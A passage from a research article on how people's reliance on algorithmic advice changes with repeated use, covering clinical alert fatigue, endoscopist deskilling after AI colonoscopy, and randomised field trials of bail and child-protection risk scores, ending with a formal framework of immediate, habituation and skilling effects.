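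People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers two different processes. A clinician may get so many alerts that she can't pick out the important ones, which Ancker and colleagues call cognitive overload. Or she may stop responding to a particular alert because she has seen it so often, which they call desensitisation. A clinic can reduce overload by sending fewer alerts, but retiring old alerts or changing how they look would work better against desensitisation.

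To find out which process was at work, Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as for vaccines or diabetes tests, and about 1,000 drug alerts, which together come to roughly twenty messages every working day. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

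These two rates measure slightly different things. A drug alert appears when the doctor is already placing an order, so accepting it means changing a decision, which is reliance. A reminder usually appears when the clinician opens the patient's record. She may have already planned to give the vaccine, so the 19% includes some agreement rather than reliance.

The results for reminders fit the overload explanation. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. But acceptance was about the same among clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits.

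Lack of time during a visit could explain much of the 30% drop, even if nobody was overloaded or tired. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If the total rises to 4.2 and she acts on the same number of reminders as before, the share she accepts falls by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error. The comparison is also mostly between clinicians, and those who receive more reminders tend to have sicker patients, for whom a flu vaccine may not be the most urgent matter.

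Repeated alerts are also hard to interpret, because an override looks the same in the log whether or not the clinician read the alert. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians overrode repeat reminders for the same patient 88% of the time if they had overridden the first one, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Some clinicians may have closed repeats without reading them, but overriding again can also be the right response, since a patient who refuses a vaccine in October will probably refuse it in November.

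Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation in 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. They suspect this was because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. For two others, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

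Embi and Leonard (2012) did find a decline. Doctors' responses to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Perhaps doctors lose interest sooner in a request that mainly benefits researchers. The results may also differ because many clinicians in New York were already getting thousands of messages a year before the new reminders arrived, and may have become desensitised to reminders in general. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this could have hidden a further decline. Six reminders is also a small sample.

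Acceptance also depends on who receives the alert. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, a roughly fourfold difference that remained after Ancker and colleagues accounted for how ill the patients were. They suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more alerts because they have less training in pharmacology. A clinic's acceptance rate could therefore rise because it hired more nurse practitioners, even if no individual clinician responded differently.

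If useless alerts cause fatigue, removing them should make people respond to more of the remaining alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant ones. This drop could have occurred without any change in fatigue. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital retires 50 that they always override. They then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even though they treat each of those alerts as they did before. To show that pharmacists had become more responsive, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the same kinds of alerts before and after the change.

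### Newer alerts and advice on request

More recent alert systems seem to have similar problems. Hospitals increasingly use wearable sensors that track patients' vital signs and alert staff when something looks wrong. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from these devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Staff who got many false alarms, or alarms they could do nothing about, began to ignore alarms, including some that could have been signs of a patient getting worse. In some cases, staff switched the alarms off or avoided using them because they had found them exhausting.

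The review covers wearable monitors in general, not machine learning specifically. A better model could reduce false alarms, but the remaining alerts would not necessarily be useful, because a correct alert can still repeat what a nurse already knows or arrive when she can't act on it.

Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* repeatedly brought up the timing of alerts. They said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Most of the reminders in New York appeared at that moment, which may be one reason clinicians accepted so few. Some interviewees felt less fatigue from alerts they found useless. One said that staff didn't rely on the alerts they got, "so there's no fatigue involved there". In a survey of alert fatigue, clinicians could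 therefore report the least fatigue at hospitals where they have stopped reading alerts.

A clinic can avoid unwanted interruptions by giving advice only when the clinician asks for it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs primary care centres in Nairobi, moved to this approach. Its first system used decision trees to show reminders for some common conditions, but the rules couldn't handle the variety of patients. Penda then introduced a language model that commented on the current visit when the clinician asked. In an internal safety audit of 100 randomly selected cases, Penda found some improvements in care after clinicians received this feedback, and it then developed the tool further.

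Advice on request shouldn't cause alert fatigue in the usual sense. But a clinician will probably ask for it when she already has doubts, so she may never get advice on the mistakes she doesn't suspect. If she asks less often after six months, she may have lost interest or learned to predict the model's advice. The notes she writes before asking could help distinguish the two, since they should improve if she has learned something.

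### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. The standard measure of how well endoscopists search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI systems can analyse the video live and mark possible polyps on the screen.

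In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that used the date to decide whether a colonoscopy was done with AI. The system switched on or off automatically, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult patients.

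The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
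|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients before AI was introduced and in 8 afterwards.

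The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Similarly, the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points.

Budzyń and colleagues mention that this could be regression to the mean. If some doctors found unusually many adenomas in the autumn partly by luck, their rates would have fallen anyway. Such luck helps explain why some doctors' rates fell further than others', but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the average. The researchers had not picked these doctors for their good results, so other doctors' bad luck should have roughly balanced the good luck.

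### What else changed that winter

Nobody randomly assigned the centres to get the AI in December, so anything else that changed around then could have lowered detection. The mix of patients changed somewhat. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas, while the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they could not adjust for everything that mattered, such as the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

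The number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were more tired or had less time for each patient. He adds that new technology often comes with other changes in how a clinic works, which the study did not measure.

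Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. This weakens the argument about tiredness, because these patients at least partly replaced people who would have come for screening, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. The suspension also gives another reason to think that the patients changed, because people who had been waiting for a diagnostic colonoscopy may differ from those the centres saw in the autumn.

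In an earlier randomised trial, this system raised the detection rate by about 20%. If doctors had still found adenomas in 28.4% of patients on their own, they should have found them in about 34% with the system's help, but they found them in 25.3%. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection on days with AI too, unless the system helped much less than it had in the trial. The patients could have been different, workloads could have been heavier, or doctors could have begun to search less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

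It is also possible that the AI simply adds little in everyday practice. Many observational studies have found no benefit from it, although randomised trials usually do. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may be misleading, because endoscopists who use AI on some patients may do worse than usual on the patients they examine without it. In their own data, AI seems to help if one compares 25.3% with 22.4%, but not if one compares it with the 28.4% from before. (Even the gap between 25.3% and 22.4% is small enough to be chance.)

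### Lost skill or less careful searching

Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is similar, since they assume that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. Such a doctor could presumably still search as well as before if she tried.

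The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Shorter inspections would have suggested that doctors were making less effort. If doctors had taken as long as before and still missed more adenomas, loss of skill or poorer concentration would have been more likely explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which endoscopists moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. In a similar study of mammograms, doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Both results concern what doctors do while AI is present or expected. The harder question, as in the laboratory experiments that took the AI away, is whether these effects continue without it.

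A change in how doctors search need not be bad. In a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe it as "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, doctors might focus less on each video frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which lesions matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if doctors can no longer manage when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it.

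It is unclear whether the Polish doctors reallocated their attention in this way. If they had become better at exposing the bowel wall, they would probably have found more adenomas in easily missed places, which should have raised the detection rate. Better decisions about which lesions to treat would not have affected that rate.

In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov take a less favourable view of the eye-tracking results. They think doctors wait for the AI's markings when they should be searching systematically. This could be especially harmful for trainees, who may never learn to search well, and for the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook. The Polish detection rate did not include these lesions. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect might be larger for these lesions, since finding them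 takes more mental effort. But they describe their study as hypothesis-generating and say that trials must first establish whether the effect is real.

### Norway: after the AI was gone

A larger study in Norway did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, with a target of at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

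The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they apparently neither learned from it nor lost skill by using it. As a group they seemed to keep more than half of the gain in the last phase, without the AI, mostly because the colonoscopies were divided differently among them. Three doctors who had found polyps less often than the group average before the AI did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If every doctor had returned to their earlier rate, the group's rate would still have been about 36%. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the odds of finding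 a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This figure does not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have made polyps more common, so they could hide a small decline in the doctors' performance.

The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues think some of these doctors may have been averse to using it. Some endoscopists also found its sound signal disturbing.

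Both studies could be right, so the Polish result was not necessarily a false alarm. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors should do worst in the first weeks without it, and an average over the whole last phase would partly hide this.

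The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian one ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show a decline if a doctor started to overlook only very small adenomas, but the Polish one would. Overlooking only these would also fit the finding that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall in Poland, and would make the decline there less worrying, though not harmless.

The Norwegian and Polish results are also closer than they look. In Norway, the odds ratio for experienced doctors after the AI was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this interval, but its own interval goes up to 0.89. Both studies are therefore compatible with a moderate decline in the odds, such as 15% to 20%, although their different measures limit the comparison.

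A problem with the Norwegian study is that all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. For the less experienced doctors, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place 17 months later than in the first. Trainees might be expected to improve in that time, so an unchanged detection rate could hide some deskilling. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. Three doctors also did far too few colonoscopies in the last phase to show whether they individually became better or worse.

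Neither study measures the skilling effect directly. Both compare doctors with their own past and have no group that never used the AI, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of time.

### Japan: three years with AI in half the rooms

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), examined colonoscopies at a single centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and distributed patients equally between rooms with and without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without.

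Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they had the AI got better at finding them without it, while those who started below 25% stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, calls this reassuring and suggests that good endoscopists may learn from the AI, while weaker ones need additional teaching.

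The good endoscopists might have improved anyway. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can change for many reasons over three years, and no group worked without AI throughout. The editorial also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Still, a steep and lasting drop like the one the Polish study suggests would have been hard to miss over three years, unless ordinary improvement offset it.

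*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors in the rooms without AI found more adenomas of 6 millimetres and above, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It attributes this to the software drawing doctors' attention to tiny, trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This would also be reallocation, but a harmful kind.

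The difference in cancers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But an experienced endoscopist would probably not overlook half of all invasive cancers, even with AI drawing boxes around other things. It seems at least as likely that more patients with cancer were examined in the rooms without AI, for some reason the matching did not capture. Randomly assigning patients to rooms would have made such an imbalance much less likely.

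*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that many of the additional adenomas doctors find with AI are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents bowel cancer or deaths from it. A doctor who goes back to missing tiny adenomas when the AI is off may therefore do less harm than the lower detection rate suggests.

Little evidence exists outside colonoscopy on what clinicians can still do without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling and found it in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study.

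### Why alerts and colonoscopy might differ

Clinicians tend to ignore alerts, while in colonoscopy the concern is that doctors depend too much on the AI. The two settings differ in how quickly clinicians find out whether the advice was right, how much of it is useless, and how much work they have.

| | What the clinician finds out | Unhelpful advice | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and drug alerts, New York | Usually little, and late | 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats | No link between acceptance and number of patients or visits |
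| Wearable monitors | Often soon, by checking the patient | Many false alarms and alarms that staff could not act on | Alerts often added work and interruptions |
| AI in colonoscopy | At once whether a mark looks like a polyp, and later the laboratory result if the doctor removes it | Some marks on normal tissue | Rose in Poland just as the AI arrived |

Fast feedback could explain why endoscopists come to depend on AI. Each time the software marks a real polyp, the doctor can see that it was right. If both miss a polyp, the doctor usually never finds out, so the software may seem to miss fewer polyps than it does. A doctor who overrides a drug alert usually doesn't hear of any harm and may conclude that the alert was pointless. This explanation fits the models of selective feedback, but it is conjecture, because none of these studies varied the speed of feedback or compared clinicians who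 got more of it with those who got less.

The evidence on how clinicians respond to useless advice is better. In the New York study, clinicians accepted alerts less often when more of them were repeats, and nurses and doctors in several hospitals stopped responding to monitors that often gave false alarms. It makes sense to respond less to a warning that is usually wrong, and people in other fields do the same. But the New York study only shows a correlation, and it used repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts because Ancker and colleagues could not check by hand which of more than a million alerts were worth accepting.

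False alarms are also less disruptive in some settings than in others. An endoscopist can glance at a box on normal tissue and move on, while a drug alert interrupts an order and a monitor's alarm may send a nurse to check on the patient. This might be why endoscopists put up with false alarms that would make other clinicians switch a system off, though again nobody has tested this. Endoscopists also don't always recognise a false alarm. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors using AI remove about 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out not to be precancerous.

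Workload has the least support as a cause. In New York, the number of patients and visits made no difference to acceptance, though these are crude measures that don't capture how rushed a particular visit was. In Poland, the increase in colonoscopies coincided with the arrival of the AI, so the study can't separate their effects. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI at randomly assigned times.

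## Randomised field trials and whether they looked for learning

Randomised trials assign AI advice to cases at random, so nobody can mistake a change in the patients or in local politics for an effect of the advice, as they could in Kentucky, Virginia and Poland. But advice in one case can still affect decisions in another.

### One judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge making initial release decisions saw the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and neither if it was odd. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. Assigning cases by number works about as well as tossing a coin if nobody arranges the order in which cases are filed.

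The judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, and the recommendation was always for one of the two. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases and tracks whether defendants missed court or committed new offences. Overall, showing the judge the score made little difference to the decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

Agreement between the judge and the tool doesn't explain the near-zero average effect, because the two often disagreed. The trial recorded the tool's recommendation even when the judge didn't see it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that without the score, the judge chose a signature bond in 74.8% of cases. In 20.7% of cases, the judge did so although the unseen recommendation was cash bail. The advice could therefore have changed many decisions. It may have changed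 quite a few, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

It is harder to find out whether the score improved the decisions, because nobody knows how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomisation to get around this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges see the score in 1,000 hearings and don't see it in another 1,000.

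| | Signature bonds | Defendant stays out of trouble | Defendant does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 750 | 600 | 150 |
| With the score | 740 | 594 | 146 |

The two groups of defendants are alike on average, so about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if everyone got a signature bond. With the score, six fewer of these people got one, so six more had to post cash bail needlessly. But the judge also gave four fewer signature bonds to people who then got into trouble. We can therefore calculate the change in the number of needless cash bails, though not the total. The one assumption needed is that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

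Ben-Michael and colleagues find by this method that the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They also estimate how the score would have done alone, although it decided no cases in the trial. The defendant's behaviour shows which decision was right when the recommendation was cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but not when the recommendation was a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail. The data therefore give only a range for the score's performance. The score alone would generally have done worse than the judge did, with or without the recommendations.

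This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. But they compared judges with an algorithm that releases the same number of people, whereas the Dane County recommendation had its own cut-off, which was often stricter than the judge. A score can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still lead to more mistakes, if using its cut-off would mean requiring money from many people who would have behaved well without it. This judge may also have been one of the minority who do better than the algorithm when they override it, but the trial included only one judge, so there is no way to tell.

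### Whether one hearing affected the next

These comparisons assume that a score shown at one hearing does not affect the decision at another. Imai and colleagues checked this with a conditional randomisation test, which measures how closely decisions are related to whether other cases came with a score, then repeats the measurement many times with the scores reassigned on paper. If the real relationship is stronger than almost all of the reassigned ones, the other scores probably affected the decisions. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the test found no evidence of such an effect, but Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it may have lacked the power to detect one.

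A rough calculation shows why this warning matters. Suppose seeing a score at the previous hearing changes the share of signature bonds by 3 percentage points. A simple comparison of about 950 hearings that followed a score with 950 that followed none would detect this change only about one time in three. Yet if such effects added up over many scores, they could matter a good deal by the end of the trial.

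Raji and Liu have a different objection, which a larger sample would not answer. A judge who likes to treat all cases the same way may use the score differently depending on how often she gets it. In Dane County, the score came with about half the cases throughout, so the trial shows how the judge behaves when it is only partly in use. A court that adopts the score would normally provide it in every case. Reordering the cases can't reveal the difference, because the score comes with half of them in any order.

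The objection is sound if the judge responds to the overall share of cases with a score. Suppose she ignores the score until she has seen it in more than 70% of her past cases. If each case has an even chance of coming with a score, the chance that the share is above 70% is about 2% after 20 cases and about 0.1% after 50. She would ignore the score for nearly the whole trial, then start following it after the court began providing it in every case. The spillover test would detect no spillover, and the trial would wrongly suggest that the score had no effect on her.

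The objection is much weaker if the judge responds mainly to the last few cases. In a run of ten cases, the judge will by chance get a score in three or fewer, or in seven or more, about a third of the time. A long trial would then contain enough variation for the test, unless the judge heard cases in strict numerical order and got a score in every second one. But finding spillover would not correct the trial's result. Wang and Baiocchi show that if earlier advice affects later decisions, a trial that gives advice in only some cases generally misstates the effect of giving it in every case.

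Gradual learning is just as hard to detect, because by the thousandth hearing the judge has seen about 500 scores, whatever order they came in. To tell whether any change in her decisions came from the scores or from ordinary practice, the trial would have needed at least one other judge who never saw a score.

### Teams that screen reports of child abuse

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial with a much larger group of decision-makers. Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. In the county where the trial took place, three or four teams met each weekday morning to go through new reports. Each team had about five members, from a pool of about 170 social workers. One member looked up the family's history while another typed notes into a shared document, and the team then decided whether to send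 an investigator. About 30% of reports led to an investigation.

The tool gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home and placed in foster care within two years. The tool was a fairly simple regression model trained on past child-welfare records. The score drew on records that the workers could already look up, so it contained no new facts about the family. For a randomly chosen set of families, teams could choose to consult the score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. They remained free to decide as they liked.

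Grimon and Mills linked their sample of 4,681 to hospital records, which don't depend on whether anyone investigated the family. This avoids the selective feedback that makes bail decisions hard to evaluate. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A broader index of harm, which included other signs of abuse and neglect, fell by only 0.05 standard deviations on average, but the drop came largely from the 1% of children with the most serious harm.

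The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall. They investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. An evaluation that measured only agreement with the tool would therefore have missed the benefit.

The meeting notes suggest an explanation. When teams had the score, they wrote more about things it did not cover, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of searching the family's history, leaving them more time to think about the current allegation. The gains were concentrated in complicated reports, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

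The trial's estimates also suggest that access to the score halved the gaps in harm between groups of children, for example by ethnicity and family income, but these results are not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the results for them are particularly uncertain. The evidence is clearer that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children.

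As in Dane County, no case was left to the algorithm alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the score would have done by itself. The Dane County trial gave the same result, but the advice helped only the social workers. The teams had information the tool lacked, knew what went into the score, and discussed each case as a group. Any of these could explain the difference, as could the outcomes measured, which were injuries to children in one trial and the behaviour of defendants in the other.

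Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) ran a trial of a similar tool at a different agency. According to Grimon and Mills, team discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to show whether children were better off.

### Could the social workers have learned from the score?

The same workers handled families with and without the score, so they could have carried lessons from one group to the other. If each of the 4,681 reports went once to a team of five, the average worker took part in about 138 discussions, which is enough to pick up a habit. For example, a worker who has learned to ask what has changed since the last report can ask the same question when there is no score.

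If this happened, the families without the score benefited too, and the trial understates how much the tool helped. Workers who got used to the score may instead have examined families less carefully without it, which would make the tool look better than it was. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a similar bias in some colonoscopy trials.

One way to look for such learning is to compare the effect across quarters of the trial. The effect should shrink over time if useful habits spread to the families without the score, and grow if workers became dependent on it. An effect that stays about the same from the first quarter onwards suggests that neither happened on a large scale.

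Stable estimates don't rule out learning, though. If teams got better both at using the score and at deciding without it, the difference between the two groups would hardly change. Workers might also learn most of what they can from the score within a few weeks, before the first quarter ends.

Another problem is that serious injuries are rare, so the effect could change a good deal during the trial without anyone noticing. Suppose a trial of this size is divided into quarters, half the children in each have a team with the score, and 5% of the others are later admitted for an injury. Each quarter would have about 29 admissions without the score and, with a 21% reduction, about 23 with it. The difference of 6 has a standard error of about 7, so chance alone could easily make the estimate for a single quarter zero or twice the true effect.

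A quarter is also only a rough measure of experience, because a worker who attends every day sees many more scores in three months than one who attends once a week. Counting the scores each team's members had already seen would be more informative, but team membership changed from day to day, and not at random. If the most experienced workers tended to come in on difficult days, a comparison by experience would mix the effect of practice with that of difficult cases.

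### How often trials look for change

To find out how common such checks are, Wang and Baiocchi reviewed trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. They included trials that compared people's decisions with and without an algorithm and left the final decision to the person. The algorithm could be anything from a statistical model to a language model, but not a plain checklist. The task had to involve a yes-or-no decision or a numerical judgement, and the trial had to measure accuracy, speed, fairness or trust. Each participant had to make at least two decisions, and some had to use the algorithm repeatedly.

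Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, searched for papers, screened them and extracted the details of each trial. Wang then checked the extracted details by hand. Of the 5,000 initial results, 246 papers with 274 trials remained. Of the trials, 149 were medical, and 206 took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases. The other 68 took place in real working conditions, like the two trials above.

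For each trial, the review recorded whether the researchers took explicit steps to measure how the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use. Just allowing for similarity among one person's decisions did not count. Every trial had at least one person who used the algorithm more than once, but researchers looked for a change with repeated use, or for effects that lasted after the algorithm was gone, in only 51 trials (18.6%).

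That figure is approximate. Wang corrected Elicit's answer to this question for 36 trials, changing 22 from "no" to "yes" and 14 from "yes" or "maybe" to "no". Wang also removed 43 of the 289 papers that Elicit had accepted. Elicit probably rejected some suitable papers, and a second human reader might have classified some trials differently. Still, the count would have to be very wrong for most trials to have looked for learning.

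The trials differed in what they assigned at random.

| Assigned at random | Trials | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decision-makers | 189 | 124 kept each person with or without the AI throughout; 65 had each person work both ways, in a random order |
| Individual decisions | 52 | 46 mixed decisions with and without the AI; 6 alternated in blocks, such as whole days |
| Groups of decision-makers, such as clinics | 11 | 8 kept each group with or without the AI; 2 introduced it to groups at different times; 1 had each group work both ways |
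| Nothing | 21 | Everyone did the same task first without the AI and then with it |
| Not stated | 1 | |

The trials in Dane County and at the child-protection agency both gave each decision-maker some cases with advice and some without, the design in which carryover between cases is most direct. Trials that mix cases this way tend to have few people making many decisions, with medians of about 28 people and 51 decisions each. In trials that assign each person to work either with or without advice, the medians are about 100 people and 25 decisions each. Researchers with few doctors or judges available have good reason to mix cases, since this gives a fair comparison even with one person. But as a result, the people with the most opportunity to learn are often in trials where learning is hardest to separate from the effect of the advice.

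In some of the trials in the review, researchers did look for learning. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, for example, people kept making an AI's mistakes after they no longer had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance. The researchers would have missed both effects if they had only measured how people did while they had the AI.

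Most trials were also too short to show slow changes. The median number of decisions per person was 28, which a busy judge may exceed in a single session. Even if all 274 trials had tested for learning, most could have detected only what people learn in their first few dozen cases.

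## Which effects to measure when behaviour changes with use

Researchers usually define the effect of advice on a case by comparing the decision a judge would make with it to the decision she would make without it. This works only if her decision is unaffected by whether she got advice on other cases. Imai and colleagues made this assumption in Dane County, and called it reasonable because they analysed only each defendant's first arrest. That restriction keeps a defendant's earlier case from affecting his later one, but the same judge decided all 1,891 cases and could carry lessons from one defendant to the next.

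Suppose a judge hears three cases, and write 1 for a case with a score and 0 for a case without one. Under the usual assumption, only two decisions are possible in the third case, *D*₃(1) with the score and *D*₃(0) without it. With carryover, her decision can depend on the whole history. If she sees the score for the first time in the third case, her decision is *D*₃(0, 0, 1), and she might read the file carefully and detain the defendant. If she saw it in the first two cases as well, her decision is *D*₃(1, 1, 1), and she might trust the score and release him. In general, the decision in case *t* is

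$$D_t(Z_1, Z_2, \ldots, Z_t)$$

where each *Z* is 1 or 0. Carryover means that two histories with the same last entry can lead to different decisions. "The decision with the score" then has no single meaning. There are eight possible histories by the third case, and more than a million trillion trillion by the hundredth.

### Four histories and four effects

No trial could compare all of these, so Wang and Baiocchi concentrate on four. They differ in whether a person had advice on all earlier cases or none, and in whether the person gets it on the current case. Let *Y*(past, now) be the average outcome in case *t*, where 1 means advice and 0 means no advice. For example, *Y*(0, 1) is the average outcome when people get advice for the first time.

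This example uses invented figures for the share of correct decisions in case 100.

| | No advice on case 100 | Advice on case 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on the first 99 cases | 70% | 78% |
| Advice on all of the first 99 cases | 66% | 74% |

Each of the four effects is a difference between two of these figures.

| Effect | Comparison | Formula | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
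| Global (τ) | Advice on every case so far, against advice on none | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Immediate (δ) | Advice for the first time, against no advice | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Advice after long exposure, against advice for the first time | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Skilling (λ) | Advice just withdrawn, against never having had it | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | 66 − 70 = −4 |

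A hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool for every patient needs the global effect, and most trials implicitly aim for it. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because *Y*(0, 1) cancels out when they are added:

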